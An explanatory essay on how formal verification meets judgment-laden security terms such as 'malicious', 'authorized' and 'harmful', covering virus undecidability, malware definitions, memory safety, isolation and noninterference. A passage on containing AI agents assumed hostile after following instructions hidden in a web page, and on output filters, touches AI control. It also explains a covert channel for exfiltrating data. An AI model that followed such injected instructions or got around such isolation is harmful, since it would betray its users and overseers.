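# How "malicious", "authorized" and "harmful" are decided in cybersecurity and software

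## What a safety proof needs, and why cybersecurity looks like an easy case

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against theft, sabotage and misuse. Much of it involves separating what to allow from what to block. A firewall blocks some messages from entering a company's network, a login page rejects some users, and an antivirus program quarantines some files. People usually first state the rules in ordinary words: "keep malicious traffic out", "let only authorized users in", "refuse harmful requests". A machine cannot apply such a rule until somebody turns it into an exact test on data. Most engineers then check the test by trying it on examples and counting the mistakes.

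Formal verification is a more demanding check, in which an engineer proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the mathematics covers, including cases nobody has thought to test. Chip designers use it routinely. Some AI researchers now want to use it to keep powerful AI systems safe, and several name cybersecurity as a good place to start.

### A filter and its proof

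*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The tool outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. An exact statement of such a property is a *specification*.

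A small invented example shows the parts. Data crosses the internet in packets, which are short blocks of bytes. Near the front of most packets is a port number between 0 and 65,535, by which the receiving machine picks the program that gets the data. Port 23 traditionally belongs to Telnet, an old remote-login system that sends passwords unencrypted. Suppose a company wants a filter that drops every packet addressed to port 23. The specification is one line:

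*for every packet p, if port(p) = 23, then filter(p) = drop*

The filter program reads the two bytes that hold the port number, compares them with 23, and drops the packet if they match. The proof has two cases. If the number is 23, the comparison succeeds and the program takes the branch that drops the packet. If it is any other number, the specification requires nothing, so there is nothing to prove. Every packet falls under one of these cases, so the result holds for all packets, which a test on a million sample packets could not establish.

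Proofs about real programs run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in long arguments. Engineers therefore write these proofs in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that checks each step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker as needing only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, but a user who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust, or even understand, whoever or whatever found the proof.

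No checker can detect that the engineer wrote the wrong specification. A filter that dropped every packet would satisfy the line above, so a company that wants to receive e-mail needs another clause about what must get through. The proof also doesn't cover a Telnet server on port 2323, so a company that wanted to prevent all unencrypted remote logins could have a flawless proof and still allow them.

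Mathematicians have the same problem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog about the proof language Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A provable statement that is weaker than its readers suppose is more dangerous. OpenAI released some 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and by the post's count, about 38 of them have code that doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the results came with Lean code would have been misled.

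### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals to give AI systems this kind of guarantee. Each proposal has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, if no proof is available, a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

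The port filter barely needs a world model, since its specification relates an input directly to an output. "Nobody gets hurt" relates an output to its later effects, so the engineer has to model those effects, and any error in the model weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. They reply to critics on this point that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

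The safety specification raises a different difficulty, because the framework must be given a definition of harm. Their leading example is the wish that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They write that this becomes a formal specification "if we have a formal definition of harm" and a formal definition of causation. They add that neither is easy to formalize in general, though theoretical proposals exist.

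Later in the paper they call harm a "vague predicate", because people sometimes disagree about whether someone was harmed. They also consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. An engineer could use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with harm, but the correlation may fail once a capable system optimizes for the proxy. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system where something outside the specification defines harm. Most practical work needs much less than a complete specification. On the eight-level scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use, the top level encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, while hand-written rules for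 limited properties, such as the port filter's, are at level 3.

### Pixels and packets

In physical settings the trouble starts earlier, with the inputs. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) tries to state the requirement that a car must not run over pedestrians as a property of the car's software, which receives camera images. The property should begin "for any image containing pedestrians", but nobody has an exact characterization of what a pedestrian is or looks like, let alone one that holds in all weathers and from all camera angles. The engineer can't avoid this problem by first extracting the number and position of the pedestrians from each image, because doing that without error is the hard part of building the car.

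Researchers have found partial solutions, each of which changes what is proved. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include the simulator that generates the training images in the proof. The simulator draws each image from a list of settings, such as the number of pedestrians and their positions, so the property can refer to those settings. The proof then covers every image the simulator could produce, but it applies only to pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the behavior of the whole car instead of the vision module, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That avoids having to define a human being, although the car still needs sensors that find the objects. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model of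 perception built in one environment may fail in another. Its guarantee has two probabilities. The first is the chance that the system behaves safely if the model holds, and the second is the chance that the model holds in the new environment. Unlike a bare proof, this guarantee accounts for the chance that the model is wrong, but it needs fresh data from each new environment.

Formal proof has worked better in aircraft collision avoidance. For ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, researchers formally proved several safety properties of a neural network that gives steering advice. The network's inputs are numbers with a fixed meaning, such as the position of the other aircraft, so the proof does not have to cover perception.

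In cybersecurity, nearly every input reaches the software as discrete data, such as packets, files, logs and commands. A setting in which everything the system receives has this form is a *symbolic domain*. The port filter, for example, receives the port number itself and doesn't have to recognize it in an image. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to the whole programme because formal verification requires fully specified rules and symbols, which physics, chemistry and biology do not offer. Software does offer them, so the objection suggests that software is a good place to apply formal verification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, list "provable cybersecurity" among the improvements that could come soon, and Dalrymple and colleagues count machines that nobody can log in to without correct credentials among the "low-hanging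 fruit". Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme on this approach, makes cybersecurity the initial focus.

Even in software, a proof depends on the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. A commenter on Dickson's post raises a more basic doubt, while granting that in software even the environment can be "known to the last bit". The commenter argues that an engineer can prove that a program never writes past the end of its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the commenter cannot see how to specify, let alone prove, that the program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Part of the obstacle is size, since the proof would have to cover the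 code of every machine the program might reach, though better tools may make that easier. The other part is that "not a threat to anyone" refers to damage suffered by other people, and somebody has to decide what counts as damage, however much computing power is available.

The second part matters more now that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The Lean community certified the proof's 17 million lines the next day. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean.

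When proofs are this easy to produce, more depends on what people choose to prove. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". In the Riemann case, the certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests partly on machine checks of the proof and partly on number theorists' careful vetting of the formal statement. They could vet it because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is, whereas security staff have no agreed definition of "malicious".

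### Malicious, authorized and harmful

In logic, a predicate is an expression that is true of some things and false of others. "Addressed to port 23" is a predicate that a program can check by reading two bytes of a packet. "Malicious", "authorized" and "harmful" are *judgment-laden predicates*, because whether they apply depends on somebody's decision about intent, permission or damage. The following invented cases show how this problem arises in ordinary situations.

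*Malicious* describes a person's intent. For example, someone might write a short program that deletes every photograph in a folder to clear a laptop before selling it, while someone else might send the same program to a former partner under the name "holiday album".

An action is *authorized* if a person or body entitled to give permission has given it. It is *permitted* if the rules in force on the machine, its *access policy*, let it through. For example, a clerk leaves a job on Friday, but the IT department doesn't close the account until Monday. On Saturday the clerk logs in with the old password and copies the customer list. That access was permitted but not authorized. Access can also be authorized but not permitted, as when a ward manager approves a new nurse's access to patient records but nobody has set up the account yet. A proof that nobody can log in without correct credentials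 would still hold in the clerk's case, because the old password was still correct.

*Harmful* refers to damage that somebody suffers. A customer might ask a phone company's online assistant how to locate a phone. The answer could help the customer recover their own phone, left on a train, or track down a partner who has moved out and does not want to be found. If the phone belongs to the customer's sixteen-year-old daughter, even people who know everything about the family may disagree about whether the tracking harms her.

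The first task in specifying, labeling or auditing one of these properties is usually to find the part of the rule that cannot be decided from the bytes. Formal definitions of malware have not removed the need for this. Sometimes an engineer can then replace a word such as "malicious" with an exactly stated property. Where the word has to stay, people must label network traffic as attack or normal and software as malicious or harmless, write an access policy and check it, decide whether access that the policy permitted was also authorized, and write and apply rules against harmful use. After that, they can measure how often a detector agrees with those decisions and determine what a guarantee built on them covers.

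## Finding the part of a rule that the bytes do not settle

A rule such as "block every malicious program" mixes things a computer can check with things somebody has to decide. To separate them, an engineer first lists the data the checker will have. The *record* of a case is everything available to the checker when it must give a verdict: the bytes of the program or message, plus any attached metadata such as the sender's address or the account name. The engineer then puts three questions to each predicate in the rule, in this order:

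1. Would informed people who knew all the facts of a case agree on whether the predicate applies? If not, the predicate is *contested*, and somebody has to decide whose verdict counts.
2. Could two cases have the same record but different correct verdicts? If so, the fact that separates them is *missing* from the record.
3. Can an algorithm get from the record to the correct verdict in every case? If not, the predicate is *undecidable*.

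The order of the three problems matters because "correct verdict" has no clear meaning while people still disagree about what is correct, and looking for an algorithm is pointless if the record doesn't determine the answer. People tend to call all three problems "undecidable", although they have different remedies.

### The same-bytes comparison

Write r(c) for the record of a case c, and P(c) for the correct verdict on it, yes or no. P is a function of the record if there is a rule f such that

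*P(c) = f(r(c)) for every possible case c*

Such a rule exists exactly when no two cases c and d have r(c) = r(d) but P(c) ≠ P(d). Such a pair would require f to return both yes and no for the same input. Without one, all cases with the same record have the same verdict, and f can return that verdict.

The search for such a pair is the *same-bytes comparison*. A single pair shows that no rule over that record is always right, whether a programmer wrote it or a neural network learned it from a billion examples. The record may still be useful, because a small error rate may be acceptable. If 5% of the cases with the same record are attacks, a rule that allows them all is wrong 5% of the time, and no rule can do better on that record.

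The comparison has to cover possible cases as well as past ones. Most logs timestamp each event, so an archive may contain no two identical records even when the bytes don't settle the verdict. The engineer therefore has to ask whether the same record, timestamp included, could have been produced in a situation where the correct verdict was different.

A program that encrypts every file on a disk scrambles the data so that only someone with the key can read it. BitLocker, which Microsoft includes in Windows, does this to protect the data on a lost or stolen laptop. Ransomware does it to lock the owner out until they pay for the key. Attackers sometimes use BitLocker itself as ransomware. Kaspersky (2024), a security company, reported that attackers had used victims' own BitLocker against steel and vaccine manufacturers and a government entity. According to TechSpot, investigators found that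 attackers did the same to Romania's water agency in December 2025. Kaspersky's *Security Week 2631* describes two more cases, in Mexico and Colombia, from May and June 2026.

If the record is only the program file, one of these attacks and an ordinary use of the program form the pair, because the same file protects other people's laptops. If the record also includes the commands that were run, it provides good evidence of an attack. The attackers in the 2024 cases removed the recovery options that would have let the owners restore their files, and few owners would do that on their own machines.

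Two cases can still match in every byte when only one of them was authorized. Suppose a contractor offers to encrypt a company's laptops and keep the only keys on the contractor's own server. The contractor's script runs at nine on Monday. In one version, the director accepted the offer over lunch on Friday. In the other, the director turned it down, and the contractor went ahead anyway and plans to sell the keys back. The program, the commands, the keys and the server's address are the same in both versions. The record shows where the keys went, but not whether the director agreed to it.

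### What extra metadata can cure

The company could record the missing fact by adding a field to each request, *consent = yes* or *consent = no*, and allow disk encryption only when the value is yes. That would distinguish the two Mondays, provided the director fills in the field.

However, someone entered the value in that field. It may have been the contractor, an intruder using the director's account, or the director clicking through the form without reading it. The same-bytes comparison therefore applies to the larger record too, because two cases can both have *consent = yes* when the director agreed in only one of them. A digital signature is stronger evidence, because it shows that somebody with the director's signing key approved the request, but it doesn't show that this person was the director or that the director understood the request.

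At some point the company has to stop adding fields and declare that a certain entry settles the matter. The rule is then exact, but it is now about encryption that the access policy permits rather than encryption that the owner authorized. Disputes over consent arise in the cases where the two differ.

Some official definitions depend on facts that aren't in a program's bytes. NIST, the US standards agency, has several definitions of spyware, and most refer to software that gathers information about people without their knowledge. Under those definitions, the same installer can be spyware on one computer and not on another if only one of the users knew about the information gathering.

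Analysts can seem to disagree when they are only missing a fact. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wants, or something the user knowingly accepted as a trade-off. Two analysts who argue about such a program may be imagining different users, and may agree once they learn what this user wanted.

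*Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014) discusses "righteous malware", which states or police deploy for ends they consider good. Some people favor it, despite longstanding objections from those who deal with malware every day. Both sides may know what such a program does, who sent it and which court approved it, and still disagree about whether to call it malicious. A company can write down whose verdict counts, such as its chief security officer's. The predicate is then "the security officer has classed this as malicious", which a computer can look up. An antivirus company makes the same kind of choice when it labels such a program.

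Metadata can't remove undecidability in general either, but it can help with individual programs. A supplier can attach a formal proof that a program never alters other programs, and the customer's computer then only has to check the proof.

### Exact properties that no program can decide

The best-known undecidable property in security is that of being a virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. Nothing in this definition refers to consent or purpose. Whether a program infects others follows from its code and the machine it runs on, so if the record includes both, there is no same-bytes pair. Cohen nevertheless proved that no program can detect every virus without error:

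1. Suppose there is a perfect detector D. Given the code of any program, D always finishes, and it answers yes if the program is a virus and no if it isn't.
2. Use D to write a new program V. When V runs, it first applies D to V's own code. If D answers no, V infects another program. If D answers yes, V infects nothing.
3. Suppose D answers yes. Then V infects nothing, so V is not a virus and D is wrong.
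4. Suppose D answers no. Then V infects another program, so V is a virus and D is wrong again.
5. D is wrong about V in either case, so there is no perfect detector.

V is tailored to D, so a different detector might classify V correctly. Cohen points out that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus. But for every detector, there is some program like V that defeats it.

Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends the result far beyond viruses. It concerns properties of what a program computes (which outputs it gives for which inputs), not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine from the code, for every program, whether the program has it.

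The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose an algorithm could decide some property Q, and that a program that runs forever without output lacks Q. (If it has Q, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Some other program A has Q. For any program P, a new program can be written that runs P, discards the result, and then runs A. If P halts, the new program computes what A computes, so it has Q. If P never halts, the new program runs forever without output, so it lacks Q. An algorithm for Q would therefore determine whether any program P halts, which contradicts Turing's result.

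Evans proves the result about viruses in the same way, with an infection routine in place of A. But P might infect files itself, whether or not it ever halts, so Evans first redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system.

*Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification* (Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues, 2025) argues that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to malware, because a program's actions make it malware, not the inputs it accepts. The paper defines malware as any program that performs at least one action from a predetermined set, and proves separately that whether a program meets this definition is undecidable. It proves the same for sequences of actions that are each legitimate. It also shows that for any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system, there are infinitely many programs that the system can prove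 neither to be malware nor to be harmless. One construction attaches a malicious part to an abstract machine with 7,910 states. The standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether that machine halts, so they can't settle whether the malicious part ever runs.

These results limit practical work less than they seem to. They assume unlimited memory, but a real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it halts or repeats a state. That is impractical even for a small computer. Evans considers one with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (not 81, as the essay says). It matters more in practice that the theorems rule out only detectors that are right about every program. A detector can still be right about nearly all the programs that people encounter.

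A monitor that intervenes while a program runs can avoid the problem. Cohen thought that watching behavior would not help, and gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, though a useful one. It does this only for certain inputs, and recognizing those inputs in advance is as hard as recognizing a virus from its code. But Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioral detector could not be perfect. Both can be right, because Cohen's detector has to predict an infection, while a monitor that intercepts each attempt to change a file only has to stop one. Both still have to define the behavior that the monitor should stop, and Evans considers deciding which behaviors are malicious "highly subjective".

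Neither Cohen's proof nor Rice's theorem is relevant to that problem, because both start from an exact definition. In Cohen's proof, D is wrong about V because V plainly is or isn't a virus. If people could reasonably disagree about V, there would be no contradiction. So the proofs do not show that "malicious" has no exact definition. Anyone can give it an exact and even decidable definition, such as "the file is on this list", but few people would accept that as the word's meaning.

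Cohen describes a virus that compresses other programs to save disk space and asks the user's permission each time. A perfect virus detector would correctly report it as a virus, but somebody would still have to decide whether to block it.

### Whose intention the formal definitions use

Kramer and Bradfield (2010), in *A General Definition of Malware*, try to define all malicious software, not just viruses. In their account, malware causes *incorrectness*, meaning that a system that behaved as intended no longer does after the malware acts on it. In their notation, a system s damages a system s′ if *correct(s′)* is true and *correct(s(s′))* is false, where s(s′) is s′ after s has acted on it. They also count damage that s causes indirectly, through other systems.

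Antivirus software damages worms, so a definition of malware needs more than damage. Kramer and Bradfield start by listing every system as malware, then remove those that are clearly safe. They first remove systems that damage nothing, then systems that damage only the attackers of those harmless systems, such as an antivirus program that disables a worm. Next they remove systems that damage only the attackers of antivirus programs, and so on. Whatever is never removed is malware. Two programs that damage only each other stay on the list, because the procedure treats doubtful cases as malware.

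The construction is exact once *correct* is defined, but Kramer and Bradfield leave that definition open. They call the predicate a "plug-in", meaning that the engineer must specify what the system is intended to do but can choose how to specify it. Their example is a program that sorts a list of numbers, with the requirement that no number in the finished list is larger than a later one. This requirement is too weak, because a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would satisfy it. If an intruder's software made the sorting program do this, the system would still be correct by this specification, and the intruder's software would not count as malware.

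The same is true of the contractor's script. An engineer could define a correct laptop as one that stores its data in a way the owner has agreed to. This definition classifies both Mondays properly, but only because it includes the owner's agreement, which was missing from the record.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defines a narrower term, *exploitation*, in which an attacker takes advantage of a malfunction in a program. Dullien argues that defining a software flaw requires considering what the program would have been without it. The definition therefore starts from an *intended finite-state machine*, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input. The actual program imitates this machine on an ordinary computer. In Dullien's example, the intended machine stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under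 its own password. When someone sends a password, the machine returns the matching secret and deletes the pair.

Some contents of the computer's memory represent a state of the intended machine, and others occur briefly on the way from one such state to the next. Dullien calls all the rest *weird states*. An attacker who gets the computer into a weird state can keep sending inputs, and the program will process them in ways that nobody designed. The attacker has exploited the program if the results break a security property of the intended machine. In the example, the property is that anyone who makes n attempts to obtain another person's secret has at most an n in 2³² chance of succeeding, which is no better than guessing.

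Once the machine and the property are fixed, Dullien can prove results about particular programs. In one example, an attacker can flip any one bit of memory outside a few protected cells, and the target is a program that stores secrets. The attacker can use the flip to steal a secret if the program keeps them in a linked list, where each entry contains the location of the next, but gains no significant advantage if it keeps them in a plain array.

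These proofs depend on what the designer intended. Suppose the program also returns the oldest secret to anyone who sends the password 12345. If the designer wanted that for testing, it is part of the intended machine, and using it is not exploitation in Dullien's sense. If it came from a programming mistake, the same bytes contain a flaw. Dullien notes that programmers often work from a very incomplete specification of the intended machine, or without one.

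The two accounts can also disagree about the same event. When attackers used BitLocker to lock companies out of their files, BitLocker did what Microsoft had designed it to do, so by Dullien's account the encryption was not an exploit, even if the attackers had exploited another program to get in. By Kramer and Bradfield's definition the encryption was damage, provided that *correct* describes what the companies wanted from their computers. The parameter is the designer's intention in Dullien's account and the intention of whoever specifies correctness in Kramer and Bradfield's. Neither account refers to the attacker's intention.

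### Malice or damage

Official definitions usually refer to the attacker's intention. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program "with the intent to destroy data" or otherwise compromise the victim's data or systems. One definition of malicious code in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* requires that the code is intended to perform a function, that the function is unauthorized, and that it will have an adverse impact.

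Kramer and Bradfield reply that "malice is immaterial". They argue that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that malice is hard to distinguish from the carelessness of a young hacker who doesn't realize what the program will do. Users care about what happens to their computers, and harm can be observed.

The two approaches classify a destructive bug differently. Cohen mentions a worm program at Xerox that could spread through a network and accidentally caused denial of service, so people could not use the machines. It was not malware under the NIST definition, because nobody intended the damage, but it was under Kramer and Bradfield's, because systems that had worked correctly stopped doing so. Clarke considers it a drawback that broad definitions like theirs include such bugs, though these definitions avoid the difficult task of inferring intent. Clarke also sees gaps in intent-based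 definitions, which can leave out a worm released to counteract a harmful worm, or one that only demonstrates that an idea works.

The distinction between a bug and an attack matters to the people who respond, though it may not matter much to a user who has lost a year of files. The author of a bug will usually help fix it, while an attacker will look for a way around the fix.

A failed attack causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose someone e-mails a company a program meant to erase its payroll records, but the program needs an old version of Windows and crashes on the company's computers. The program is still malware by the NIST definition, because the sender intended the damage. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, likewise defines an attack as an attempt, so a failed one counts.

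Under Kramer and Bradfield's definition, a program is malware if it damages at least one suitable system, which need not be the one it arrived on. The answer therefore depends on which systems the engineer includes. The program is malware if the old version of Windows is among them, but not if the engineer includes only the company's current computers. If the sender made a mistake that stops the program from working anywhere, it is harmless by this definition, whatever the sender wanted.

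This case also weakens the claim that harm has the advantage of being observable. Nobody observed any harm here, and a filter that acted only after harm occurred would be too late. The filter has to predict what the program would do on some machine, a problem that Cohen and Turing proved undecidable for programs in general.

Some practitioners define malware by how a program is used rather than by the program itself. Zeltser, in *What is Malware?*, defines it as code used to perform malicious actions, so a program's capabilities matter less than what somebody does with it. Hexacorn's *Malware*, a blog post by a security specialist, tests the idea on awkward cases, including ransomware written for teaching and Windows Explorer used to delete every file on a drive. The post proposes counting any action that changes a system's state to an undesirable one, which leaves open who decides what is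 undesirable. It ends with the admission that its author no longer knows what malware is.

Damage is usually a better starting point for a specification than intent, because a company can write down in advance what its own computers must keep doing but not what a stranger has in mind. Such a specification also covers destructive bugs, which the company presumably wants to stop too. But someone deciding afterwards whether to call the software vendor or the police still needs to know what the sender intended.

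## Replacing the word with a property that can be stated exactly

An engineer can often leave "malicious" out of a requirement. Suppose a bank worries about malicious requests to its web server. It could require that no request, from anyone, can overwrite the server's program. This requirement covers every request, including malicious ones, so the bank doesn't have to decide which requests are malicious.

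Security engineers have worked out several requirements that can be stated exactly. Each rules out a whole class of attacks, as long as the assumptions behind the proof hold. But people still have to specify some things before the proof can start, such as which data are secret.

### Memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has reserved, within the limits of the block it is using, and only while it still holds that block. Many programs written in C break this rule on certain inputs. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014. Many websites used OpenSSL for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser could send the server a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still alive. The message included its own length, which OpenSSL failed to check. Someone who sent a single byte but gave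 its length as 64,000 got back that byte and whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or secret keys.

The specification that excludes this doesn't mention attackers:

*for every input, every memory access falls inside a block that the program holds at that moment*

Proving this line for OpenSSL would have ruled out Heartbleed. It would also have ruled out attacks in which an overlong input overwrites neighboring memory and gives the sender control of the program. Memory errors are a common way for programs to enter what Dullien calls weird states.

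Memory safety needs some human input, though less than most security properties. The programmer decides what goes into each block of memory. If a program keeps a customer's name and password in one block and sends the whole block to anyone who asks for the name, it leaks the password even though every access is within bounds. The programmer also decides what happens when an access would go out of bounds. Many memory-safe languages stop the program, so an attacker who finds an input that triggers the stop can take the service offline repeatedly. Memory safety also doesn't prevent attacks that use a program's ordinary functions. For example, an attacker can use BitLocker to lock a company out of its own files without any out-of-bounds memory access.

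### Protocol conformance

A protocol specifies which messages two programs may exchange and in what order. Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote servers, and an SSH server should open a session only after the client has proved its identity. Until 2018, servers built on the libssh library had a flaw that let anyone skip this step. An attacker could send the message that means "login succeeded", which only the server is supposed to send, and the server would open a session. The attack required no memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not have prevented it.

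In a May 2026 call for proposals from ARIA, the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann outlines a specification for an SSH server. For any input, and any order of events, the server must either do what the SSH standard prescribes or reject the input. When Poll and Schubert wrote out the protocol formally, they found that some mature SSH implementations violated parts of the standard.

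The human input here is the standard, which a committee of engineers wrote. If the standard has a flaw, a program that follows it perfectly has the flaw too. In 2014, the Triple Handshake attack let a malicious server impersonate its visitors to other servers, even when the programs involved followed the TLS standard of the time. Ammann therefore asks for results showing both that a TLS server follows the protocol and that the protocol is sound under the usual assumptions about cryptography.

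Somebody also has to decide who may log in. In Ammann's specification, the server opens a session only for an "authorised principal", which in practice means an account on the server's list. An intruder who has stolen the key to a listed account can therefore log in while following the protocol exactly.

### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage after an attacker has taken over a program. Programs run in separate compartments, and the kernel, a small trusted part of the operating system, controls every channel between them. In one design, a program can reach a particular thing, such as a file or a network connection, only if it holds a token for it, called a *capability*. A proof of isolation shows that no program can forge a token or pass on more access than it has.

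One of Ammann's proposed targets would run AI agents this way. The proof assumes that the agent is already hostile, perhaps because it has followed instructions hidden in a web page. The guarantee concerns only what the agent can reach, so the proof doesn't have to establish anything about the agent's goals.

Somebody still has to decide which tokens to give an agent. An agent that can read a mailbox and send e-mail can send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger without breaking isolation. The owner could take away the token for sending, but then the assistant couldn't answer e-mail. In another of Ammann's targets, every output of an AI system goes through a chain of filters. The proof would show that no output can get around the filters. It wouldn't show that the filters correctly recognize unsafe outputs, so the system would still rely on unproved filters to decide what is "unsafe".

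A firewall isolates a whole network, and people have to choose which packets it passes. How hard that choice is depends on who needs to connect. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. It would protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once had their own wires and now run over the internet. For a link between two known machines, the rule can simply be to pass only packets that carry cryptographic evidence that they came from the machine at the other end, so the operator never has to describe an attack. An online shop can't use such a rule, because its firewall has to let in orders from strangers, including people paying with stolen cards.

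### Noninterference

Two programs can be unable to open each other's files and still pass information through something they share. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define a stricter property, *noninterference*, that excludes this. Sort the users of a system into secret and public. Take any sequence of commands w that the system might receive, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all the secret users' commands deleted. If out(w) is what the public users see after the sequence w, the requirement is

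*out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every sequence w*

In other words, the public users must see exactly what they would have seen if the secret users had done nothing.

Suppose a company's director (the secret user) and a visitor (the public user) both save files on a disk with 10 free blocks. Neither can open the other's files, but both can check how much space is free.

| Commands | Visitor's answer, shared disk | Visitor's answer, 5 blocks reserved for each |
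|---|---|---|
| Director saves a 3-block file, then visitor asks for free space | 7 | 5 |
| Same sequence with the director's command deleted | 10 | 5 |

The answers differ on the shared disk, so the system violates noninterference even though the visitor never opened a file. A spy program in the director's account could use this leak to send a confidential report out of the company one bit at a time. The program saves a one-block file to signal a 1 and deletes it to signal a 0, and the visitor reads each bit by asking for the free space. With separate reservations, the visitor's answer depends only on the visitor's own commands. Deleting the director's commands doesn't change that answer, so the equation holds for every sequence and the channel is closed.

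Nobody can detect a violation by watching a single run. The answer 7 is correct for the disk, and it indicates a leak only when compared with the 10 from the other run. Engineers therefore have to establish noninterference from the system's design, usually by proof.

The definition also applies to sabotage. It can require that a helicopter's flight controls receive the same signals even if every command from an untrusted component, such as the camera, is deleted. If this requirement is met, nobody who takes over the camera can steer the helicopter through it.

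The proof covers only the outputs that the model includes. If the visitor's answer takes longer to arrive when the director is busy, the delay reveals that the director is busy, but an equation about the answers alone doesn't cover the delay. The 2013 proof of a version of noninterference for seL4, a capability-based kernel, does not cover timing. An engineer can add timing to the list of outputs and prove more. Power consumption and radio emissions are harder to add because they depend on the physical chip.

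### Deciding which secrets to release

Strict noninterference would rule out most useful systems. A login page has to check what somebody types against a secret password, and a person who gets the reply "wrong password" learns one thing that the password is not. An encrypted message crossing a public network depends on the secret text inside it. Engineers therefore have to write exceptions for which facts about the secret data may come out, which researchers call *declassification*. Dullien's security property, which allows an attacker no better odds than guessing, is one such exception.

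Such a rule can release more than its author intended. Suppose a firm treats each salary as secret but allows its payroll program to publish the average. Ten employees earn £40,000 on average. An eleventh joins, and the average rises to £41,000. Anyone can now work out the newcomer's pay:

*11 × £41,000 − 10 × £40,000 = £51,000*

The program has published only averages, so a proof that it obeys the rule would be correct. The firm could publish only once a year, or only after several people have joined or left, and a new proof could show that the program follows the new rule. The staff would still have to decide how much they are willing to let others learn about their pay, and they may not agree.

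### ARIA's case for defenders

Ammann's call makes an ambitious case for proving such properties about much more software. Attackers currently have an advantage because a defender has to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws. Ammann argues that this advantage results from how people build software and isn't inherent in cybersecurity. The argument is limited to "pure cyber", meaning operations "conducted by sending bits through wires" against code that an attacker can reach over a network or a bus (the wiring that connects a machine's components). Ammann argues that these attacks succeed by driving code into states its designers didn't intend, and that "there is nothing left for the attacker to find" if engineers specify the allowed behavior and prove that the program never leaves it.

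The best precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a helicopter, and those systems withstood intense attacks by professional testers. In one test, the attackers started with full control of the compartment that ran the helicopter's camera and could not reach the flight controls. This is strong evidence for isolation in particular, because the proof did not depend on the camera software being sound.

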